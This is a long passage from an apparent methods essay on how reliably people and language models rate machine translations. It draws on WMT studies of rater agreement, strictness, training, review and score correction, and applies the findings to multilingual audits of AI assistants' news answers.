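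The last row gives reason for caution about audits that report how many answers had any flaw. In the 2023 data, when one rater found no errors in a text, another nearly always found at least one. The texts were long, about 144 words in the English–German part, and translators can easily disagree about whether one slightly awkward phrase in several paragraphs is an error. The EBU's 81% figure depends on the same kind of judgement, because it includes answers with a single trivial flaw.

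For translations from English into Hindi and into Thai, alpha between the two human annotations was close to zero or negative, so one annotator's score did not help predict the other's. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed much better with one set of annotations than with the other. Almaghout and colleagues conclude that the other set probably has problems and that models can help detect such cases. The difference in agreement is a sensible reason to recheck the annotations, but it does not show which set is better, because models tend to overlook minor errors and may therefore agree more with lenient annotators.

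Uniform quality could also lower alpha, because all the Hindi and Thai translations came from a single system and small disagreements have a larger effect on alpha when scores are close together. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because the Russian-to-English translations also came from a single system and were among the few that reached 0.667.

For Egyptian Arabic, by contrast, alpha between human raters was above 0.90 for every kind of text in the 2025 WMT data. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, and raters had instructions to give a translation in the wrong variety a score of 0. The raters applied this rule consistently, so most of their agreement required no judgement of severity.

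A simplified calculation shows how much such a rule can raise alpha. Suppose two raters both give 60% of the translations a 0. They score the other 40% with no agreement whatsoever, each choosing numbers at random around an average of 80 with a standard deviation of 10. Alpha for numerical scores uses squared differences, so the observed disagreement is

Do = 0.4 × 2 × 10² = 80

and the expected disagreement is twice the variance of all the scores:

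De = 2 × (0.6 × 0.4 × 80² + 0.4 × 10²) = 3,152

Alpha is therefore 1 − 80 / 3,152 ≈ 0.97, although the raters did not agree at all on the translations that needed their judgement.

### Different raters, same translations

The studies so far mostly compared raters from the same group. Differences between groups matter more for a multilingual audit, because each language has its own raters. Two studies had several groups annotate the same translations. Kocmi and colleagues used English–German translations to test ESA, and Popov and colleagues used English–Russian translations to test RATE.

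| Raters | Scheme | Errors per segment | Major errors per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English–German** | | | |
| 8 bilingual speakers | ESA | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| 10 translators | ESA | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 10 experienced MQM annotators | MQM | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| WMT's MQM annotators | MQM | 3.37 | 1.11 |
| **English–Russian** | | | |
| WMT's ESA annotators | ESA | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| In-house evaluators | ESA | 3.34 | 1.68 |
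| 13 professional translators | RATE | 4.66 | 1.74 |

Groups that used the same scheme reported very different numbers of errors. The second ESA group for German found more than twice as many as the first, and WMT's MQM annotators found six times as many as the other MQM group. In the Russian comparison, the in-house evaluators marked nearly eight times as many major errors as WMT's annotators, 1.68 against 0.22. Some groups that used different schemes reported almost the same number of major errors. In German, these were the bilingual speakers, who used ESA, and the 10 experienced annotators, who used MQM. In Russian, they were the in-house evaluators and the professional translators.

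Such a gap would largely determine the result of an audit. If major errors were scattered at random over the segments, the share of segments with at least one would be 1 − e^(−m), where m is the average number of major errors per segment. This formula gives 20% for WMT's Russian annotators and 81% for the in-house evaluators, on the same translations. Real errors cluster in difficult passages, so the true shares are probably lower, but the two groups would still report very different failure rates.

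The additional errors that the stricter groups marked included major ones. In German, about a third of the errors were major in every group, regardless of how many it marked. In Russian, the major share rose from 34% among WMT's annotators to 50% among the in-house evaluators, so more than half of the additional errors were major.

Popov and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the raters' qualifications and the time they took. The in-house evaluators were native speakers of Russian who had passed a test of advanced English, and their median time was about 2.5 minutes, against 34 seconds for WMT's annotators. Popov and colleagues call the two protocols identical, but they also gave their own evaluators examples of major and minor errors in Russian translations. Those examples may have changed how the evaluators distinguished major errors from minor ones, which would help explain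 the larger share of major errors.

The times are also uncertain, because the 34 seconds appear to come from Kocmi and colleagues' English–German experiment rather than from the Russian annotations. WMT's Russian annotators took about 68 seconds a year later, so the in-house evaluators may have taken only about twice as long, not four times. They may also have taken longer partly because they found more errors to mark. The comparison therefore shows that groups with nominally the same instructions can differ greatly, but not how much of the difference comes from skill, time or the added examples.

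A newer study, *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), gives a better idea of what skill adds. Two groups annotated the same 600 Russian translations using the same RATE instructions and training materials. The experts were professional translators who had passed an editing test and an interview. The "assessors" had good English but were not required to have training in translation. WMT's own ESA annotations provided a third comparison.

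| Raters | Median time | F1 with the experts | Share of the experts' major errors that they marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 14 minutes | 0.46 | 65% |
| Assessors, two translations side by side | 5 minutes | 0.43 | 56% |
| Assessors, one translation at a time | 5 minutes | 0.38 | 50% |
| WMT's annotators | about 1 minute | 0.21 | 27% |

The experts took nearly three times as long as the assessors but agreed with other experts only slightly better when both groups saw two translations together. Their advantage was larger for major errors. Showing the assessors one translation at a time reduced agreement more than their lack of formal training did. WMT's annotators, who spent about a minute per segment, missed nearly three-quarters of the major errors, but 62% of the errors they did mark matched one that an expert had marked.

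This suggests that giving raters five minutes instead of one, with thorough instructions, helps more than replacing competent raters with professional translators. The evidence is imperfect because WMT's annotators used a different scheme, and because the comparison uses experts as the standard, which favours other experts who have learned to look for the same things.

An older comparison shows a larger effect of expertise. Freitag and colleagues had both crowd workers and professional translators score translations on the same scale from 0 to 6. For German, the crowd workers' average scores for the ten versions ranged from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. The two groups nearly agreed on the best human translation but differed by a point and a half on the worst machine translation. For Chinese into English, the professionals ranked the two human translations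 first and second, but the crowd workers preferred a machine translation to both. The untrained crowd workers seem to have missed many of the errors that separated good translations from merely fluent ones.

Carelessness explains some of the missed errors. As an attention check, Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words, as in "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense". The ESA raters marked the nonsense in only 56% of cases and the MQM raters in 76%. The ESA raters scored the damaged version lower in 86% of cases, so they often noticed a problem without highlighting it. A count of marked errors can therefore understate what raters noticed.

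### Agreement on the severity of the same error

Most of these differences arise because raters mark different errors, but raters also disagree about the severity of errors they have both found. When Kocmi and colleagues' MQM annotators marked the same error a second time, they gave it the same severity in 58% of cases. This is barely better than chance. About a third of all the errors they marked were major, so grading at random would have produced the same severity in roughly 0.67² + 0.33² ≈ 56% of cases. Their agreement with WMT's annotators on severity was only 47%. These comparisons are rough, because two overlapping marks may refer to different errors, and the errors found twice may include more major ones than the rest. Even so, the results give little reason to trust a single rater's choice between minor and major.

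The experts in *Beyond Prompts* had more time and agreed more often. About 65% of the errors that one expert graded as major (level 4 or 5) matched an error that another expert also graded as major. The other expert had missed the rest or considered them less serious.

The study also counted how often one expert graded an error as major while a second expert found the same error but placed it at level 1 or 2. This happened with about one in six of the major errors that the experts found. Popov and colleagues call this under-rating, but that may be unfair to the second expert. When errors are selected because one rater placed them near the top of a scale, other raters will place them lower on average, because the selection includes errors whose severity the first rater exaggerated. Selecting errors that one rater graded as minor would instead make the other raters appear to over-rate them.

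Disagreements of this kind can largely cancel out when many raters' work is combined. The two sets of expert annotations used as the standard had almost identical totals, with 5.48 and 5.22 errors per segment, of which 1.13 and 1.11 were major, although any two experts agreed only moderately on which errors there were. Each set combined the work of many people from a pool of 35, so strict and lenient experts balanced each other. An audit with many raters per language can benefit in the same way. However, combining raters within a pool does not remove differences between the pools, which were the largest differences in the German and Russian comparisons.

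### Language models as raters

A language model can annotate every language with the same instructions, which makes it an attractive alternative to separate groups of people. Almaghout and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B on their translations. None of the four is a leading model today, and the team switched off reasoning for two of them.

In 25 of the 70 language pairs, Gemini agreed with human annotators significantly better than the humans agreed with each other, and in seven it agreed significantly worse. Twenty of those 25 were pairs without English, where human agreement was poor, so Almaghout and colleagues rightly warn against concluding that the model could replace people there. On the 2025 WMT data, where people used the simpler ESA scheme, Gemini's agreement was better in 8 of 44 combinations of language and text type and worse in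 20.

The models agreed least with human raters on minor errors. On the 2023 WMT data, F1 for minor errors was 0.12 to 0.17 between models and people, compared with 0.33 between people. For major errors, the best models reached 0.43, close to the 0.45 between people. The weak agreement on minor errors matters less for an audit that counts only significant issues than for one that also reports smaller flaws.

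The models also failed on Egyptian Arabic. Like the human raters, they were instructed to give a translation in the wrong variety a score of 0, but they gave high scores to accurate translations in Modern Standard Arabic. As a result, alpha between models and people was negative. The human raters were clearly right, and an auditor who had relied on a model would have missed a fault in more than half of the translations.

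Newer models are considerably better at finding errors. In *Beyond Prompts*, GPT-5.4 reached an F1 of 0.49 with the Russian experts, slightly above the 0.46 between experts. When Claude Opus 4.6 merged its own report with those from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the F1 was 0.52. The merged report included 82% of the major errors the experts had marked, while another expert found 65%. Annotating 10,000 segments cost about $1,720 with the three models and $85 with GPT-5.4 alone, while a single round of expert annotation would have cost about $48,900.

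The result depends partly on how the researchers match errors. The single models tend to highlight more text, so they lose their advantage if a mark earns credit only in proportion to how much of it overlaps with the expert's mark. For an audit, finding the right error usually matters more than highlighting the exact words, so a method that doesn't reduce credit for partial overlap seems more relevant.

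The team also used the instructions and examples it had developed for Russian to test GPT-5.4 on five other language pairs. The next table compares the results with the agreement between two human annotators.

| Language pair | Scheme | F1 between people | F1 between GPT-5.4 and people | Share of one person's major errors that another person marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Russian | RATE | 0.46 | 0.49 | 65% |
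| Chinese–English | MQM | 0.43 | 0.50 | 63% |
| English–German | MQM | 0.36 | 0.39 | 49% |
| Czech–German | ESA | 0.27 | 0.28 | 29% |
| English–Italian | ESA | 0.23 | 0.19 | 37% |
| English–Chinese | ESA | 0.17 | 0.18 | 18% |

GPT-5.4 agreed more with human annotators where the annotators agreed more with each other. When two annotators mark mostly different errors, as they did for English–Chinese, no model can match both. The low values in the last rows are therefore weak evidence of GPT-5.4's ability in Italian or Chinese. They may also reflect the annotation scheme as much as the language, because WMT's ESA annotators mark few errors.

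Instructions also made a large difference. With an older model, GPT-5.2, F1 ranged from 0.27 to 0.39 depending on how the researchers described the task. Adding two examples on which several experts had agreed raised it to 0.46, while examples from ordinary WMT annotations made the model perform slightly worse than it did with no examples. A claim that GPT-5.2 agrees with experts is therefore incomplete unless it includes the instructions the model received.

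Models also differ in strictness. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had similar F1 scores, 0.49 and 0.47, but GPT-5.4 reported 1.55 major errors per segment and Claude 0.77, while the experts reported 1.01. An auditor who switched from one model to the other would count half or twice as many major errors in the same translations. DeepSeek-V3.2 reported 6.12, six times as many as the experts. Using one model for all languages removes the differences between human rater pools only if that model is equally strict in every language. The Egyptian Arabic result shows that this assumption can be badly wrong.

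Some of the additional errors that models report are probably real. In a separate test, experts annotated 600 Russian translations, read a report by three models combined, and then revised their annotations. The number of errors they marked rose from 5.60 to 7.04 per segment, but major errors rose only from 1.00 to 1.11. The models had reported 8.09 errors per segment, so the experts did not accept everything. Nobody checked whether the revised annotations were more accurate, so the experts may have found errors they had overlooked or simply deferred to the report.

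### From translations to assistant answers

These figures all come from ratings of translations. Assistant answers have no original to check against, and two journalists who consult different sources may notice different errors. Raters are therefore likely to agree less on which flaws an answer contains than they did in the best translation studies.

On the other hand, an audit needs agreement only on whether an answer fails, and two journalists can fail it for different reasons. Suppose each journalist has a 60% chance of noticing any given serious flaw, independently of the other. If an answer has one such flaw, they reach the same verdict in 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of cases, barely more than the 50% expected from coin tosses. If it has three, each journalist fails it with a probability of 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%, and they agree in 88% of cases. Agreement is therefore easiest on very bad answers, and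 it should become harder as assistants improve and more of the failing answers contain a single flaw. The Croatian annotators similarly agreed least about the best translations.

Language models face an additional difficulty when they rate assistant answers. A model can check a translation against the original, but to check whether an answer is true, it may rely on its own knowledge or a web search. If it learned the same outdated fact as the assistant, or finds the same bad source, it will accept the mistake. High agreement between a model and human raters on translations therefore doesn't show that the model can find factual errors in news answers.

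The Egyptian Arabic case is also relevant to audits with automatic failures, such as the EBU's rule about missing links. Any two raters who follow that rule will agree on the roughly 280 Gemini answers without a direct link. These answers would raise agreement on the final verdicts even if the raters disagreed about most of the cases where they had to judge how serious a flaw was. It would be more informative to exclude the automatic failures and calculate agreement on accuracy and context separately.

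## Training raters and correcting their ratings

Differences between raters are easiest to fix before the main work starts. Within one rater pool, calibration usually means choosing suitable people, briefing them, having them all rate the same few answers, discussing the disagreements, revising the definitions and testing the raters. During the main work, the auditor checks whether the raters still apply the scale the same way. Researchers have tested some of these steps much more thoroughly than others.

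### Selecting and briefing raters

There is good evidence for selecting raters carefully. In the study by Freitag and colleagues, automatic metrics could outperform untrained crowd workers. But formal qualifications matter less than one might expect. Russian raters who were not required to have translation training came close to professionals when they had five minutes per segment. For news answers, the equivalent rater is probably someone who knows the subject and has time to open the sources.

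Discovering an unsuitable rater late can mean discarding much of the data. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, excluded one of their eight Chinese–English raters, who had marked far more errors than the others. They dropped every segment this person had rated, which left 220 of 377.

Better instructions also help. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compared the original ESA instructions with a new version that has clearer guidelines, an interactive tutorial and a scale in five-point steps, with a description for each range. For example, a score of 45 to 60 out of 100 means that the main ideas come across but the translation needs substantial revision. Under the new instructions, invented text is always a major error, and a translation in the wrong language gets 0.

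Professional translators then rated English–Japanese translations with each version. On average, two raters' scores for the same translation differed by 15.9 points with the old instructions and 13.4 with the new ones. With the new instructions, raters also marked more errors (3.5 per segment instead of 2.8) and took about 10% longer. This is a moderate improvement, but because the guidelines, tutorial and scale all changed together, it is unclear which of them helped. The paper also reports more stable rankings with the new version, but its figures for stability are nearly identical (0.964 and 0.962).

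Raters also need less training if they have fewer things to decide. ESA raters don't have to learn the MQM categories, and Kocmi and colleagues found that ESA raters agreed better than MQM raters, both with each other and with their own earlier ratings. An auditor should ask whether the audit needs a difficult category before adding training on it.

### Pilot round and qualifying test

In a pilot round, all the raters grade the same 20 or 30 answers independently and then discuss the ones they graded differently. The auditor should save the original grades before this discussion, because they are the only record of how much the raters agreed on their own.

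The discussion has to establish why the raters disagreed, since only some disagreements call for a new definition. If one journalist accepted the claim that NATO has 30 members and another knew that Sweden had joined, the first needs better access to the facts. But two journalists may agree on the facts about Putin's years in power and still disagree about how serious the error in Perplexity's answer is. In that case, the auditor can close the gap in the definition by adding a rule. The raters need fresh answers to test the new wording, because they will remember what the group decided about the old ones.

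There is little direct evidence that pilot rounds improve agreement. Yan and colleagues' translation experts still agreed poorly after two practice rounds, though the study had no untrained group for comparison. The health workers who graded harm after a training session did about as well as the hospital managers who had no training session. The practical case for pilot rounds is stronger, because auditors can find and fix failing definitions before the audit starts. If they change a definition halfway through, they have to grade the earlier answers again.

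A qualifying test consists of answers on whose grades experienced raters have already agreed. Short tests are unreliable. With ten answers and a pass mark of eight, a rater who grades 60% of answers correctly has a 17% chance of passing, while one who grades 80% correctly has a 32% chance of failing. With 30 answers and a pass mark of 22, these chances fall to 9% and 13%.

Software can build such tests into the rating form. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) describes a free program for evaluating translations that lets the organiser specify that a tutorial item has a certain error or deserves a certain score. Raters who get it wrong see a warning and cannot continue until they get it right. This is a good way to teach the scale but a weak test, because a rater can get through by trial and error.

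### Checks during the work

Pearmut can also hide check items among the ordinary ones. It records whether the rater passes but does not tell them. A typical check item is a translation with a few words of nonsense in it. An audit of news answers could use an answer in which the auditor has changed a date.

Test items with nonsense answers catch raters who have stopped reading carefully, but they don't measure strictness, because lenient and strict raters will both call nonsense a serious error. To check strictness, the auditor has to include borderline answers that the pool of raters agreed on during the pilot.

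Drift is a gradual change in strictness, for example when a journalist gets used to missing context and stops considering it significant. The auditor can look for it by having raters regrade some early answers without seeing their first grades. Some grades will change even without drift. In *Contrastive ESA*, the same rater's two scores for the same translation differed by 6 to 14 points on average. The auditor can therefore check whether the changes mostly go in one direction. If a journalist regrades 20 answers and changes five grades, three up and two down, that looks like ordinary inconsistency. If all five move in the same direction, the auditor should talk to the journalist, because that would happen by chance only about 6% of the time.

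If raters see the answers in random order, drift in their ratings affects all assistants about equally. The raters in *Contrastive ESA* could also return to earlier screens and correct their ratings, which helps when someone settles on a view about a recurring flaw only after the tenth example.

### Review by a second rater

Riley and colleagues studied what happens when someone reviews a finished set of ratings. Professional translators annotated errors in news translations from Chinese into English and from English into German, with three translators per document. One of the three then reviewed their own annotations, and the other two reviewed each other's. Two of the three also each reviewed annotations made by a language model. Reviewers could delete, change or add annotations, and did not know where the original ones came from.

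The table shows what they did with every 100 original marks. Ranges cover the two language pairs.

| Original marks made by | Kept | Changed | Deleted | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer | 81–83 | 6–8 | 10–11 | 30–41 |
| Another rater | 62–67 | 12–13 | 21–25 | 55–59 |
| A language model | 48 | 23–28 | 25–29 | 174–202 |

Reviewers trusted their own marks most and the language model's least. Even when they reviewed their own work, they added about three or four times as many error marks as they deleted. The main benefit of the review was finding the many errors that the first pass had missed.

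For every 100 errors that another rater had marked, reviewers deleted 21 to 25 and added 55 to 59, raising the total to about 134. If they could only have deleted or changed existing marks, as in the EBU/BBC quality check, the total would have fallen to between 75 and 79. The results may differ for news answers, and many of the added errors were presumably minor, but an auditor who reviews only the failed answers should expect to miss some errors.

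Reviewing a random sample of the passed answers would give an estimate of how many have significant issues that the raters missed. For example, if journalists pass 66 answers and a reviewer finds a significant issue in 4 out of a random 22, then about 12 of the 66 probably have one. The margin of error is wide with so few answers, but the estimate becomes more useful when the auditor combines results from many newsrooms.

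The reviews also increased agreement between separate groups of raters. Riley and colleagues compared one rater's annotations with those of the other two, so neither side had seen the other's marks. Character-level F1 was between 0.31 and 0.35 before the review and between 0.36 and 0.39 after both sides had reviewed their work. Part of this gain may be due to chance, because raters who mark more text will overlap more often. But chance overlap does not explain why the groups also agreed more often on which of two translations was better or whether they were equal. That agreement rose from about 53% to 57% for Chinese–English and from 57% to 65% for English–German.

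Reviewers can also be too trusting. To test this, Riley and colleagues planted false errors in one document per language pair. They picked one or two words at random that none of the three raters had marked and labelled them as a major error. Reviewers left 13% of these false errors unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German. Individual reviewers varied widely. The median reviewer kept 9% and 14% respectively, but one English–German reviewer kept 79%. An auditor can run the same test by adding a few invented "significant issues" to the reviewers' pile, to identify reviewers who confirm most of them and so are not really checking.

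### Starting from a language model's marks

A language model can mark the errors first instead of a person. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), GPT-4 marked errors in English–German translations, then professional translators corrected the marks and scored each segment. The researchers compared the results with ordinary ESA ratings of the same translations.

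| | Without the model | With the model's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Share of errors graded major | 37% | 46% |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Time per segment | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Time per error | 71 seconds | 31 seconds |

The time per error fell by more than half, but mainly because the model had supplied most of the error annotations. The time per segment fell by only a tenth. Riley and colleagues likewise measured time savings of 12% for Chinese–English and 2% for English–German. The main gain is therefore in the number of errors found.

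That gain depends on how thorough the raters are without help. GPT-4 marked more than three times as many errors as Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan's unassisted raters. In Riley and colleagues' study, which used a similar GPT-4 tool and a fine-tuned Gemini model, the human raters found 2.7 times as many errors as the models. Both studies used translations from the same year's competition, so the raters probably account for much of the difference. Even Riley and colleagues' raters benefited somewhat from starting with a model's marks, because their annotations then agreed better with the reviewed human ones.

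Raters may accept whatever the model has marked and overlook the rest. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan tested this by inserting nonsense words and leaving them out of the model's marks. Raters who saw the marks highlighted the nonsense in 71% of cases, compared with 56% for those who didn't, so the marks did not stop them from reading. However, they scored the damaged version lower than the intact one in only 76% of cases, compared with 86% for raters without marks. Raters also accepted 84% of the model's marks just before an item with nonsense words and 73% just after it, which suggests that an obvious mistake made them more careful. Current models make fewer obvious mistakes than GPT-4 did, so raters may now have less reason to stay alert.

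The change in severity is at least as important for a multilingual audit. When raters saw the model's marks, they found more errors, graded a larger share of them as major and gave lower scores. If newsrooms in three languages used pre-marked answers and the others did not, those three would probably report significant issues more often for answers of the same quality. Even if all the newsrooms used the same model, it might detect a larger share of the errors in German than in Lithuanian.

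Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan also estimate that skipping the segments in which the model found no errors would save up to 24% of the budget and hardly change the results. That may be fine for ranking translation systems, but in an audit, any answer in which the model found no errors would pass without a person reading it.

### Rating answers side by side

Raters are more consistent when they see several versions of the same text together. Song and colleagues had the same translators annotate translations one at a time and in pairs. When two translations contained the same error, a rater who saw them separately often marked it in one and missed it in the other. Consistency in marking shared errors rose from 27% to 68% for Chinese–English and from 45% to 79% for English–German when raters saw the pair together. It also rose, though less, between translations that were not shown together, so the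 raters may have learned what to look for.

Comparing translations makes raters more consistent with themselves, but it improved agreement between raters less, and they can still disagree about what matters. Krippendorff's alpha for judgments of which translation was better rose from 0.22 to 0.25 for Chinese–English and from 0.23 to 0.36 for English–German. Asking raters which translation they preferred, without marking errors, gave an alpha of 0.24 for both language pairs.

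*Contrastive ESA* tested up to four translations at a time:

| Translations on screen | Time per segment | Average difference between two raters' scores | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 seconds | 20.0 points | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55 seconds | 19.0 points | 1.3 |
| 3 | 54 seconds | 17.0 points | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59 seconds | 19.0 points | 1.6 |

The researchers recommend three. The time savings could be much larger in an audit of assistants, because a journalist who has spent two hours establishing the facts for one question could use them to check all the assistants' answers to it.

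Two effects could distort an audit, however. A translation scored about half a point lower on average when it appeared next to stronger ones. That hardly matters on a 100-point scale, but nobody has tested how often it would change whether a borderline answer passes. Scores also rose when raters saw three translations at once instead of one. All ten sets of translations scored 2 to 7 points higher, and the human translation moved from fifth place to third. Every newsroom should therefore see the same number of answers at once.

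### Who rates which answers

Even well-trained raters differ in strictness, so the auditor has to assign them carefully. Song and colleagues had the same three people rate every system's translation of a given document, so that a strict rater would lower every system's score and the comparison between systems would stay fair. They took this rule from a 2024 paper by Riley and others, which showed that careful assignment can reduce the noise from differences between raters.

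The alternative is to give each rater the next item at random from a common pool. This is easier to organise and still works if someone drops out. But as Zouhar and Kocmi point out, a pessimistic rater may see one system more often than the others. The risk is greatest when each person rates only a few items, as the EBU's journalists did with about ten core answers each.

Other comparisons can also use the same raters throughout. *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, which compares translations of news with those of technical texts, keeps the raters the same across subjects within each language pair. Otherwise, a stricter group of raters could make one subject look harder to translate. This does not work for comparisons across languages, because few people can rate answers in 14 languages, so auditors need anchor items instead.

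### How WMT rated translations in 2026

WMT (2026) planned to combine several of these methods in its competition. People would compare translations side by side, using Pearmut and a version of ESA. They would rate nearly all the systems, but WMT would sample the weaker ones less and less as results came in.

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) analysed the published ratings. The 383 raters completed about 102,000 items and marked about 561,000 errors, 49% of them major. No rater supplied more than 3.8% of the annotations. About a fifth of the translated segments had ratings from more than one pass, and Kanojia and colleagues averaged those ratings.

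With so many raters, differences in strictness seem to have largely evened out. Translations that people had written from scratch scored 6.4 points higher than Kanojia and colleagues' own entry when the same person rated both, and 5.3 points higher when different people did. The method of averaging mattered more. Their entry ranked 13th of 44 when every segment counted equally, but 20th when they first averaged the segments within each document. Averaging by document gave more weight to spoken texts, where the entry was weakest, because each spoken text was a single segment while a software text could have 37.

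Rating the weak systems less often makes sense for a competition. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) replayed earlier WMT competitions and found that this reduces mistakes in ranking the best systems. Zouhar and Kocmi warn that ordinary significance tests no longer apply, because the results determine which systems get more ratings.

An audit that reports an overall failure rate should also avoid this method because the rate depends on how many answers come from each assistant. In the EBU/BBC study, Gemini failed far more often than the other assistants. Halving the number of Gemini answers would have lowered the overall rate from 45% to about 40%, even though no assistant had improved. The auditor would have to weight the answers to correct for this.

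### Standardising each rater's scores

If raters differ in strictness despite their training, an auditor can try to correct the scores afterwards. The usual method is to standardise them:

z = (score − rater's average) / rater's standard deviation

Song and colleagues standardised their error scores to show how far each one lay above or below the rater's usual score.

Suppose two raters each score three answers from 0 to 100:

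| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 40, 50, 60 | 70, 80, 90 |
| Average | 50 | 80 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 10 |
| Standardised scores | −1, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 1 |

If both raters scored the same three answers, the correction works perfectly. Rater A was 30 points stricter, and standardising removes the difference.

But perhaps the raters are equally strict and A was given three worse answers. The correction then removes a real difference in quality. It even reverses some comparisons, because A's best answer, with 60 points, gets a standardised score of 1, while B's worst answer, with 70 points, gets −1. Researchers cannot tell from the scores alone which of the two situations applies. According to Riley and colleagues, *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) showed that standardising can do harm in the wrong setting.

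Standardising raters' scores is reasonable when the raters scored the same answers, or when each scored a large random share of them. Song and colleagues only partly met the first condition. The three raters varied from document to document, but each saw all the systems' versions of any document they rated.

The journalists in the EBU/BBC study each graded too few answers to correct for differences in strictness. With ten answers and a failure rate of 45%, a journalist's failure rate has a standard error of √(0.45 × 0.55 / 10) ≈ 16 percentage points. A journalist who fails seven answers out of ten may be strict or may have received worse answers by chance, so a correction for strictness would mostly adjust for chance variation.

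Standardised scores also have no absolute level. If an auditor standardised the scores within each language, every language would average zero. The differences in average severity between languages would disappear, whether they came from the raters or the assistants.

### Settling disagreements

When raters grade the same answer differently, the simplest way for the auditor to reach a verdict is a majority vote. *FiRE* (2026), a study of automatic translation evaluation, uses the majority of three raters as the correct answer because single ratings can be noisy. It also compared the automatic evaluators with each rater separately and got similar results, so the vote made little difference there. If the scale has three grades, three raters can each choose a different one, so the auditor needs a rule for cases with no majority.

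A majority vote works well for grading a known flaw, but it is a poor way to find flaws. If each of three raters has a 60% chance of noticing a serious flaw, independently of the others, at least two will notice it in about 65% of cases, which is hardly better than a single rater, while at least one will notice it in 94%. If each rater's chance is only 40%, at least two will notice it in 35% of cases, which is worse than a single rater, and at least one in 78%. An auditor should therefore collect every flaw that any rater reports, check that each is real, and only then have all three raters vote on how serious it is.

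Another option is to have an adjudicator decide the disputed answers. This costs less than a third rating of every answer, and the same person can decide similar cases alike. But the adjudicator's strictness then determines the ratings of all the borderline answers in a language, and the adjudicator never sees a flaw that both raters missed. Since adjudicators usually see the raters' reasons, they may also side with whoever writes more persuasively.

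Discussion resolves disagreements between raters best when they have different facts. A journalist who has found a court ruling, for example, can settle the matter by showing it to a colleague who relied on an old article. When raters disagree about severity, the more senior or stubborn person may prevail, which does not make the rating more accurate.

The auditor can also leave a disagreement unresolved. *In the Blind* averages repeated ratings. In *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark*, Küpers (2026) plans to have two translators independently translate the same 30 sentences into each of two Namibian languages, and to publish both versions without declaring one correct. An audit could similarly report how many answers both raters marked as failures and how many only one did.

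Agreement after a discussion does not measure reliability. Suppose two journalists independently grade 100 answers, agree on 75, and then discuss the other 25 until they agree. Their final agreement would be 100% whatever grades they settled on, and two other journalists might have settled many of the 25 differently. The audit should publish the 75%, along with a chance-corrected coefficient calculated from the original grades.

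To measure how reliable verdicts are after discussion, the auditor needs a second pair of journalists to grade and discuss the same answers without contact with the first pair. The auditor can then compare the two pairs' final verdicts, much as Riley and colleagues compared reviewed annotations from separate groups.

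## Telling rater strictness apart from real differences between languages

Journalists in one newsroom can grade the same answers and discuss their differences, but newsrooms that work in different languages usually have no answers in common. If Finnish journalists report more significant issues than Portuguese journalists, you can't tell from the ratings alone whether the assistants answered worse in Finnish or the Finnish journalists were stricter.

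Health surveys have the same problem. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, quote the economist Amartya Sen on Kerala, which has the highest life expectancy of any Indian state and also the highest rate of reported illness. Bihar has low life expectancy and poor medical facilities, yet one of the lowest rates of reported illness. People in the United States report even more illness than people in Kerala for the same diseases. Presumably people who see a doctor more often learn about more of their illnesses. In an audit, a newsroom with many specialists and plenty of time may find flaws that a smaller one would miss, so a language could seem to have the worst answers because its raters found more of the flaws.

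In the EBU study, the share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67%, but nine of the 14 languages had only one rater pool. At least one difference between languages was real, however. The assistants were significantly less likely to omit all direct sources when they answered in English. Strict raters cannot have caused that difference, because software can detect links. Accuracy and context cannot be checked automatically in the same way.

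### How imperfect raters change the reported rate

Suppose the assistants give 1,000 answers in each of two languages, and 400 of the answers in each language actually have a significant flaw. The raters in pool 1 catch 90% of these and wrongly flag 10% of the other answers. The raters in pool 2 catch 70% and wrongly flag 3%.

| | Pool 1 | Pool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True failures | 400 | 400 |
| True failures that the raters flag | 360 | 280 |
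| Other answers that the raters flag | 60 | 18 |
| Reported rate | 42% | 29.8% |

The answers are equally good in both languages, but pool 1's rate is 12 points higher.

Epidemiologists correct for imperfect medical tests with a formula that also works here. Sensitivity is the share of true failures that the raters flag, and specificity is the share of other answers that they pass. The reported rate is made up of true failures and false alarms:

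reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For pool 1, the true rate is (0.42 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.32 / 0.80 = 40%. For pool 2, it is (0.298 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.268 / 0.67 = 40%. Equal reported rates can also be misleading. If pool 2 had reported 42%, as pool 1 did, the true rate in its language would have been 58%.

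The correction only helps if the auditor knows each pool's sensitivity and specificity. Using pool 1's values for pool 2 would give 25%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 30%. The correction also makes the result less precise. With 120 answers, pool 2's reported rate has a margin of error of about 8 points. This grows to 12 points after the correction if the auditor knows the two values exactly, and to about 17 if they were estimated from 30 true failures and 30 other answers.

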